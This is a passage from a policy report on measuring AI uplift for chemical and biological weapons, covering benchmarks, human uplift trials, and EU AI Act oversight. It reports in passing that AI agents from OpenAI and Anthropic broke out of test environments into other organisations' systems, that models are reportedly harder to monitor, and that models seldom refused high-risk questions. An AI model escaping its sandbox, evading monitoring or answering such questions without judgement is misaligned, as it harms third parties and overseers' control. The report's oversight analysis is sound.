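DualChem also tests models' judgement. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's potential for misuse was. Even when a model recognised that a question had harmful uses, it usually answered anyway. Answering is not in itself a failure, since most people who ask such questions are probably doing legitimate work. It is more worrying that the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said her team had expected more refusals in such cases.

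Scale presents DualChem partly as a measure of how much a chatbot could help a novice. The benchmark measures the quality of the help, but measuring how much novices benefit from it would require a trial with novices. Scale also sells testing services and hopes to build similar benchmarks for the government in other fields, so independent checks of its results would be useful.

The centre has published less about biology. NIST lists the "evaluation of computational chemical and biological capabilities, including biomolecular prediction and design" among the centre's tasks. This would cover the specialised tools that the British scores mostly leave out, but NIST describes the work without reporting results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a NIST consortium of companies, universities and other organisations has a task group for sharing methods of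 testing chemical and biological security. The consortium dates from the Biden administration, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not made records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments public.

A common method for measuring uplift may come next. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* and invited comments until 22 February. If companies and agencies adopted the same method, officials could compare results that are now based on different questions, baselines and types of user.

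### Institutes in other countries

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, India and France also have AI safety institutes or similar bodies, several of which cooperate with Britain. The French research institute Inria agreed to a partnership with Britain in February 2024, and Canada's institute did the same that spring. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on good practice in testing and to share research findings.

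The institutes' best-known joint work lies outside chemistry and biology. In July 2025, for instance, a joint exercise tested how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Such exercises are a poor guide to each country's own testing, because a government might test for chemical and biological risks and keep the results secret. But they help the institutes agree on methods, which is also the purpose of their international network. A smaller institute can then use British or American results without recruiting its own virologists and building a laboratory.

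### Access by agreement

British and American officials can test unreleased models only if companies agree, because no law obliges a developer to give either institute access. Neither institute can block a release. The British institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary collaboration. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that test results help companies strengthen their safeguards and make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decision to the company. The American centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also aim for voluntary product improvements. The executive order of June 2026 added a formal route for access, but only for measuring cyber capabilities.

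Voluntary access has worked better than a sceptic might have expected. Companies have shared models before release, and they often give the American centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the underlying ability. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Companies benefit from cooperating because they get free advice from specialists with security clearances and can fix weaknesses before customers or attackers find them. Voluntary access also let governments start testing without waiting years for a law.

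A developer that controls access to its model also controls much of the test. It can decide which version to supply, how early to supply it and whether evaluators may fine-tune it. This is a problem in practice, since the British institute has often lacked access to fine-tuning. A company could also stop cooperating when its model is worrying, which is when a government most needs the test, and the public might not find out.

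Officials can download and test open-weight models without permission, but only once the models are available to everyone. One example is the American centre's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST dates to April 2026.

Britain's October 2026 budget gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The institute was already the best-funded government agency that regularly tests advanced models (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The money can pay for staff, computing and laboratory work, but companies may still refuse to give the institute access to their models.

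The same package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, for which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits and other support. According to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit, separate from the institute. But Britain increasingly depends on the same companies for access to the models it tests and for help with its defences, which could make it harder for ministers to confront them over a bad result.

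### What to publish

The British institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, for good reason. A detailed test of whether a model can help with a dangerous procedure has to identify the important steps and specify a good answer, so publishing it could help people who want to cause harm.

Secrecy also keeps the test useful. AI developers train models on public text, and a model that has seen the questions may score well without any wider ability. Max Fenkell of Scale gave this as the reason for keeping the DualChem data private. The argument applies to harmless questions too.

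As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the questions are relevant, the marking is accurate or the experts were suitable. This matters because early research in the field was weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found them often speculative or limited in the maturity and transparency of their methods. The British institute has since published more detail than many of those studies did, including the number of questions, the expert baselines, what its protocol scores mean and how it calculates statistical uncertainty. Readers can use this information to find weaknesses in a headline figure, but not to repeat the test.

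The institute also withholds the names of the models in its Trends Report, which it says is meant to show general trends and not to compare companies. It could name the models without revealing its test questions, and in 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when it published evaluations of their hacking abilities. There is some security argument for anonymity in biology, since a ranking could direct an attacker to the most helpful model. This argument is strongest for open-weight models with weak safeguards and weaker for a well-guarded model that the developer can monitor and correct. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to cooperate, which would matter less if the institute had a legal right to test their models.

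A reasonable compromise would be to keep the questions secret but let independent scientists with security clearance examine them, repeat some of the marking and publish their opinion of the method. Governments could also name a model once its developer has had time to correct the problem, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. Without such steps, the published results are of limited use to officials outside the testing institutes. For example, an American health official carrying out the assessment proposed in the 2023 bill could have learned from the Trends Report that models were improving quickly at biology, but not which companies had developed those models.

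## Experiments that measure how much AI helps people in the laboratory

A model can do well on a biology test and still be of little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or which answers to believe. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with help from AI models scored 28 per cent, about half of what the latest models scored on their own. The novices probably used older models, so the comparison is rough, but they seem to have got much less out of the chatbots than the chatbots could produce. Researchers therefore have to study people to measure uplift, because a model's test score does not capture it.

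### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to two groups that attempt the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't, for example by being more motivated. The group without AI is equally important, because if 30 per cent of people with a chatbot complete the task, the uplift from AI could be large or zero, depending on how many would have completed it with a search engine.

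The scientists who judge the results should not know which group each participant was in. In good studies, researchers also register their main measure of success in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that most early studies were small or dealt only with written work. OpenAI gave biological questions to 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most mild uplift from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. Two laboratory studies in 2025 had eight and ten participants. The ten were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their results tended to favour the AI group, but groups of five are too small to support firm conclusions.

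### What 4.7 times the odds means

The AI Security Institute compared non-experts who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. Both groups wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic material. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is well above one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

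The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p / (1 − p). The institute's Trends Report gives the odds ratio without the success rate of either group, so converting it to probabilities requires assuming one of those rates. If 20 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 with AI, which is a chance of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54 per cent. AI would then make success 2.7 times as likely. The ends of the confidence interval would give chances of 41 and 66 per cent.

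The answer depends heavily on the assumed starting point:

| Assumed chance with the internet alone | Chance with AI at 4.7 times the odds | Increase in chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. In fact, AI multiplied the odds by almost five, which is close to the increase in chance only when success is rare. The article also says that the institute tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the institute's laboratory checks served to validate its scoring scale. The odds ratio of 4.7 measures how well people wrote protocols, not how well they could carry them out.

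Scientists also misreport odds ratios as ratios of accuracy. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. But 4.16 is the odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

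The gain in that study was large on most of the eight sets of tasks, but there was none on the long-form virology tasks. Novices scored 0.58 on those without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Uplift on one written task therefore does not reliably predict uplift on another.

### What the British institute says about laboratory work

The AI Security Institute also reports that beginners in its own experiments managed difficult laboratory work with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. This suggests that beginners can succeed with AI, but the institute gives no success rate for similar people without it, so nobody can calculate how much the model helped. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

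The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of these results. As of 25 November 2026, its list of published posts included no fuller account of them.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

The most detailed public evidence on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that the organisation ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so the results are closer to what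 the models could do than to what an ordinary customer would get.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

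Four people with AI did so, or 5.2 per cent, against five people without it, or 6.6 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | Success with AI | Success with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
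| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. AI did seem to help people grow cells. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.

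Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value very probably lies in that range, which extends from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than two and a half times the chance. The estimate is a ratio of probabilities, unlike the British figure of 4.7. It deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

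The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. The researchers chose its size expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

A very large benefit would have been easier to detect. Judging by the internet group's results, if AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people with AI should have finished, but only four did.

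### Who paid for the trial

The study's funding was private and came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies; the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but kept control of it. Staff at six technology companies, including the three whose models the participants used, also helped design or run the study. These companies had an interest in a reassuring result, but advance registration and blind marking left them little opportunity to bias the findings.

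No government agency is listed as a funder, and none ran the trial. Active Site says its advisory board included experts from government, so officials may have influenced the work. The researchers also assigned people to groups using a public random-number service run by NIST.

Governments could commission such trials themselves. The British institute has already commissioned one on hacking, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. That randomised trial involved 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

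### How both findings can be true

The British study measured whether a person could produce a good document, a task at which AI systems have an obvious advantage because they write fluently. The American trial measured whether a person could produce living cells, correct DNA and a working virus. The studies may also have used different models, and the British institute doesn't say which ones its non-experts had.

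Low completion rates can also hide a real benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of writing a feasible protocol from 20 to 54 per cent, and that anyone with a feasible protocol has a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success rises from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, researchers should expect about one success without AI and two with it. They could not distinguish that difference from luck, even though AI had nearly tripled the chance of success.

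The detailed records of the American trial fit this explanation fairly well. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. People with AI started more tasks and got further, but usually didn't finish them. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success, though the trial can't show how often.

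### The argument about hands-on skill

Many biologists think that a lack of practical skill is the main obstacle for a novice and that a chatbot can do little about it. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Even the best written advice can't replace that. Some of the trial's results support this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

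Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Staff at SecureBio disagree that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. Its researchers had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because it requires careful technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher.

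Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, and a later analysis suggests that bad advice was a large part of the reason. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, a task done on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

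By the new count, only 29 people made both choices correctly, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the physical work could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The AI models had often given incorrect advice about the choices. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

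This weakens the claim that the trial showed a fixed limit on how much AI can help beginners. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they respond better to badly written questions. Still, the 41 per cent may overstate the effect of choosing correctly, since people who did so may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even among them, 17 out of 29 failed. Wrong advice and lack of skill probably both held novices back. Newer models have probably reduced the first problem, but nobody has yet tested by how much with human participants.

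The trial also differed from a real attack. The participants' work was easier because they were given a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined person could learn to use AI better than the participants did. They had only four hours of training in it, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

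These results all concern novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers, but no large laboratory trial has tested this.

### Trials with newer models

No completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. The nearest equivalent is a study in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer Reflection. Ten novices used Reflection's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The study cannot support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because it had no group using the internet alone and so could only compare one model with the other. Reflection also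 says that the result is not statistically significant. It says that its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out on its own. Such tests may become more important as automated laboratories spread, but this one involves no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift.

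Trials with people are slow. Companies released four new frontier models while the American trial was running, according to one of its authors, writing for the research organisation METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He considers finding skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since a leading set of biology test questions can cost more than the trial did. He proposes running a trial about every six months, either funded jointly by AI companies or led by safety institutes, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release.

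The first trial should make later ones easier to interpret because it estimated how many novices succeed without AI, a number experts had disagreed about. If a future trial found that AI raised completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points, officials would know this was a large change from a low starting point.

A six-monthly schedule has one serious limitation, which METR acknowledges. It relies on the developer being able to tighten a model's safeguards after a trial shows that the model gives dangerous help. The developer can do this when the model runs on its own computers, but not once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

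## Laws and standards that make developers assess the risk

British and American officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks themselves and report to a regulator, the AI Office of the European Commission (the EU's executive arm). The act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. South Korea, China and some American states have adopted rules or guidance with similar aims, but not all of these are binding.

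### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act reserves its strictest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* explains that a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. A chatbot that gave many novices real help with a chemical or biological weapon would plausibly qualify.

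*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also classify a model this way on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

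A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its size, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and its *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls 10²⁵ an initial figure. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance thought the threshold might soon be out of date. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

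The larger gap for chemistry and biology is in the coverage of specialised tools. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. A tool that generates protein sequences or molecules probably fails that test, however capable it is, and the Commission can't designate a model as posing systemic risk unless it is general-purpose. By contrast, Biden's order used the same 10²³ threshold to make developers of large biological sequence models report to the government.

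### The legal duties and the Code of Practice

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the test, as the law firm Hannes Snellman sets out, so notification can come before training ends. Article 55 of the Act imposes four main duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises: evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; document and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market by then.

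In a July 2025 statement quoted in ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, the Commission gives "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" as an example of a systemic risk. Article 55 itself does not mention these weapons.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the duties in Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. As CSET explains, developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The Code's description of the CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and it includes help with acquiring or releasing a weapon as well as developing one. It therefore avoids the doubts about "novel" and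 "develop" in the American bill of 2023. But the Code treats CBRN as a single risk, so a company could test biology thoroughly and chemistry lightly.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, the part relevant to this report, and Meta declined to sign.

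### One model from training to report

Suppose that a company is training a chatbot and expects it to pass 10²⁵ operations. The company has signed the Code, so it follows the procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text from a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. (The model and its test results in this example are invented.)

The company first needs a framework, a standing document that describes how it will assess and reduce risk. If it notifies the Commission of the new model on 1 April, it must confirm the framework by 29 April and then wait at least two weeks after confirming it before releasing the model. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it already has. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted.

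The company next identifies the model's risks, which must include CBRN threats even if it thinks the model is harmless. It then writes scenarios in as much detail as it considers appropriate. One might involve a science graduate who wants to make a known agent, and another a trained chemist who connects the chatbot to molecule-design software. Under the Code, companies must consider software that others can reasonably be expected to combine with the model. The assessment can therefore cover specialised tools that the Act does not cover directly, if a chatbot operates them.

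To analyse each risk, the company gathers general evidence, such as published studies and past incidents, and tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include question sets, attacks by testers and uplift studies with human participants, but the company chooses the methods. Suppose the chatbot outscores virologists on troubleshooting questions, and novices write better protocols with it than with a search engine. The company must then estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be. This goes further than most institutes' published tests, which measure only capability. However, the Code allows the estimate to be a single word, such as "moderate", which, like the Department of Homeland Security's old rankings, gives no expected number of deaths.

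The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN it has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the new model has not reached. In this example, a model reaches the lower tier if it gives novices significant help with known agents, and the higher tier if it helps specialists with agents worse than any known. The invented chatbot has reached the lower tier. The company's framework must already describe the safeguards required at that tier and justify accepting the risk with them in place. The decision must include a safety margin, partly because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do.

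The Code does not define "acceptable", either as a number of expected deaths or as a tier that applies to every company. Two developers could get the same test results and make different decisions while each follows its own framework.

If the company finds the risk too high, it cannot proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by removing some material from the training data, blocking dangerous answers or limiting access to vetted users. These safeguards must be robust against attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company plans to distribute the model. After adding them, the company repeats the identification, analysis and decision steps.

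Finally, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office that justifies the decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report contains all the relevant test results, compares them with human scores where possible, and gives the level of risk both with safeguards and with the model's full abilities drawn out. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can read some of the model's answers themselves. This is far more than the British institute publishes about any model.

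The report is due by the day of release. A company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it first supplies an interim one. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. Officials may therefore start reading about a model's chemical and biological abilities after customers have begun using it. By contrast, the pending American AI Security Act would generally make developers wait for a government review.

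After release, the company must send an updated report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is about to replace the model. If the model contributes to someone's death, the company must send a first report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to someone's health, the limit is 15 days. These deadlines would matter in a chemical attack, where victims fall ill quickly, but in an outbreak investigators might take months to connect the disease with a chatbot, or might never do so.

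The Code generally expects independent evaluators to help test a model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one or the company can't find anyone qualified. After release, the company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-safety exception applies. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The full reports go only to the AI Office, so the public otherwise sees summaries.

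### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce these duties. It has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

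Enforcement normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and other information, and can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026), but a recall would achieve little for an open-weight model.

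The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered model testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Officials also sent guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations.

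According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, all the companies replied, but on 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

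Sources differ on whether to call this an investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as the first test of enforcement. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. But in November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible later step, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

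None of the published questions deals specifically with chemical or biological weapons. Virkkunen told reporters that current risks lay mainly in cybersecurity and that the use of advanced models to develop biological weapons was a more serious danger for the future (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Those priorities are understandable after a summer of hacking incidents. But regulators have a chance to limit the damage from a hack after it happens, whereas they would want to find a dangerous biological capability before anyone used it.

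### The Commission's own CBRN tests

The Commission has contracted out work on these weapons but has not published any test results. In 2025 the AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for outside help in assessing general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the organisation's announcement of 2 February, describes three years of work in which the consortium will write threat models and scenarios with the AI Office, propose risk thresholds, assemble benchmarks for the scenarios and test frontier models against them. It will also brief officials on new models and incidents.

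Starting from threat models makes sense. Many existing benchmarks measure what is convenient to ask, so assessors have to guess how a score relates to an attack. If the consortium first identifies which steps stop an attacker, it can design tests for those steps. The thresholds could also give the AI Office a common standard for judging the tiers that companies wrote for themselves.

The budget is modest for this task. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million over three years, roughly what the American laboratory trial with 153 novices cost. The consortium will therefore probably rely more on computer-based tests and existing studies than on new laboratory trials.

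It will also rely on people who already advise other governments. SecureBio (2026), which covers biological threats for the consortium, says it previously won a contract for such evaluations from the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Few organisations have this expertise, so sharing it saves time and helps make results comparable. But a mistaken assumption about which biological skills matter could affect both American and European tests.

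The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment. It has not given details or a date.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have rated their models

Companies had begun to assess their models against capability tiers before European law required it. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. A higher level, "Critical", includes helping experts create dangerous new threats.

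OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High rating as a precaution, so the rating does not mean that OpenAI had measured substantial uplift. The company also added the safeguards that the rating requires, including monitoring for dangerous requests.

Such a precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer and puts safeguards in place without waiting for a laboratory trial, which might not settle the matter. The American trial with 153 novices, for example, could not have justified a High rating on its own or ruled one out for a newer model.

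Anthropic had made a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against CBRN misuse before establishing that the model needed them. By September 2026 it had made a more definite finding. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic judges that the model has reached the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds but not the higher one. Broadly, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could cause much greater harm.

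In the terms of the European Code, Anthropic has placed Opus 5.5 in one risk tier, with at least one tier above it. The threshold concerns only how much help the model could add without safeguards. The system card therefore does not mean that a novice with the model can make a weapon, or that the version on sale gives this help freely.

The companies' thresholds are similar enough for a rough comparison, since each separates help for novices with known weapons from help with new ones. But "meaningful" help may be more or less than "significant" help, and each company judges its own tests. An official would need to run the same tests on both models to learn which was more dangerous.

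These ratings also seem to conflict with Virkkunen's description of biological weapons as a future risk, because two of the largest developers already run safeguards on the assumption that their models could help with known agents. She may have meant attacks rather than capability, in which case there is no contradiction. But a regulator that waits for an attack before asking detailed questions would lose the main benefit of making companies report early.

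### The objection that companies grade themselves

Under the Code, the developer writes the tiers, chooses the tests, runs many of them, decides whether the results are acceptable, and benefits commercially if they are. It may also know more about the model than anyone else, which would make its errors hard for others to spot. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue in an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

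The companies' precautionary ratings are some evidence against the most cynical version of this objection, because a developer that cared only about looking safe would be unlikely to announce that its model might help people make weapons. But such announcements can also attract customers by suggesting that a model is very powerful, and Virkkunen has said that warnings about catastrophe could be part of companies' marketing. The ratings also provide little evidence about whether companies have missed dangerous capabilities or rated them too low.

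Defenders of the European system can reply that self-assessment is only the first step. Officials receive the full report, can question the company under threat of a fine and can evaluate the model themselves. A company that expects an inspection has more reason to test honestly. Regulators in other fields also let manufacturers do much of the testing, since a public body could hardly repeat it all. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports.

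This reply is persuasive about the law but much less so about practice so far. Before the powers took effect in August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered it access to a model with advanced hacking skills, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to demand anything, had already tested Mythos. A regulator may therefore get access to a model sooner by having technical staff whom companies trust than by having legal powers, though only the legal powers help if a company refuses.

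The hacking incidents also showed a weakness in the duty to report, since companies cannot report what they do not know. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Likewise, a company could not report a dangerous ability in chemistry that its tests had missed, and only an independent test would be likely to reveal it.

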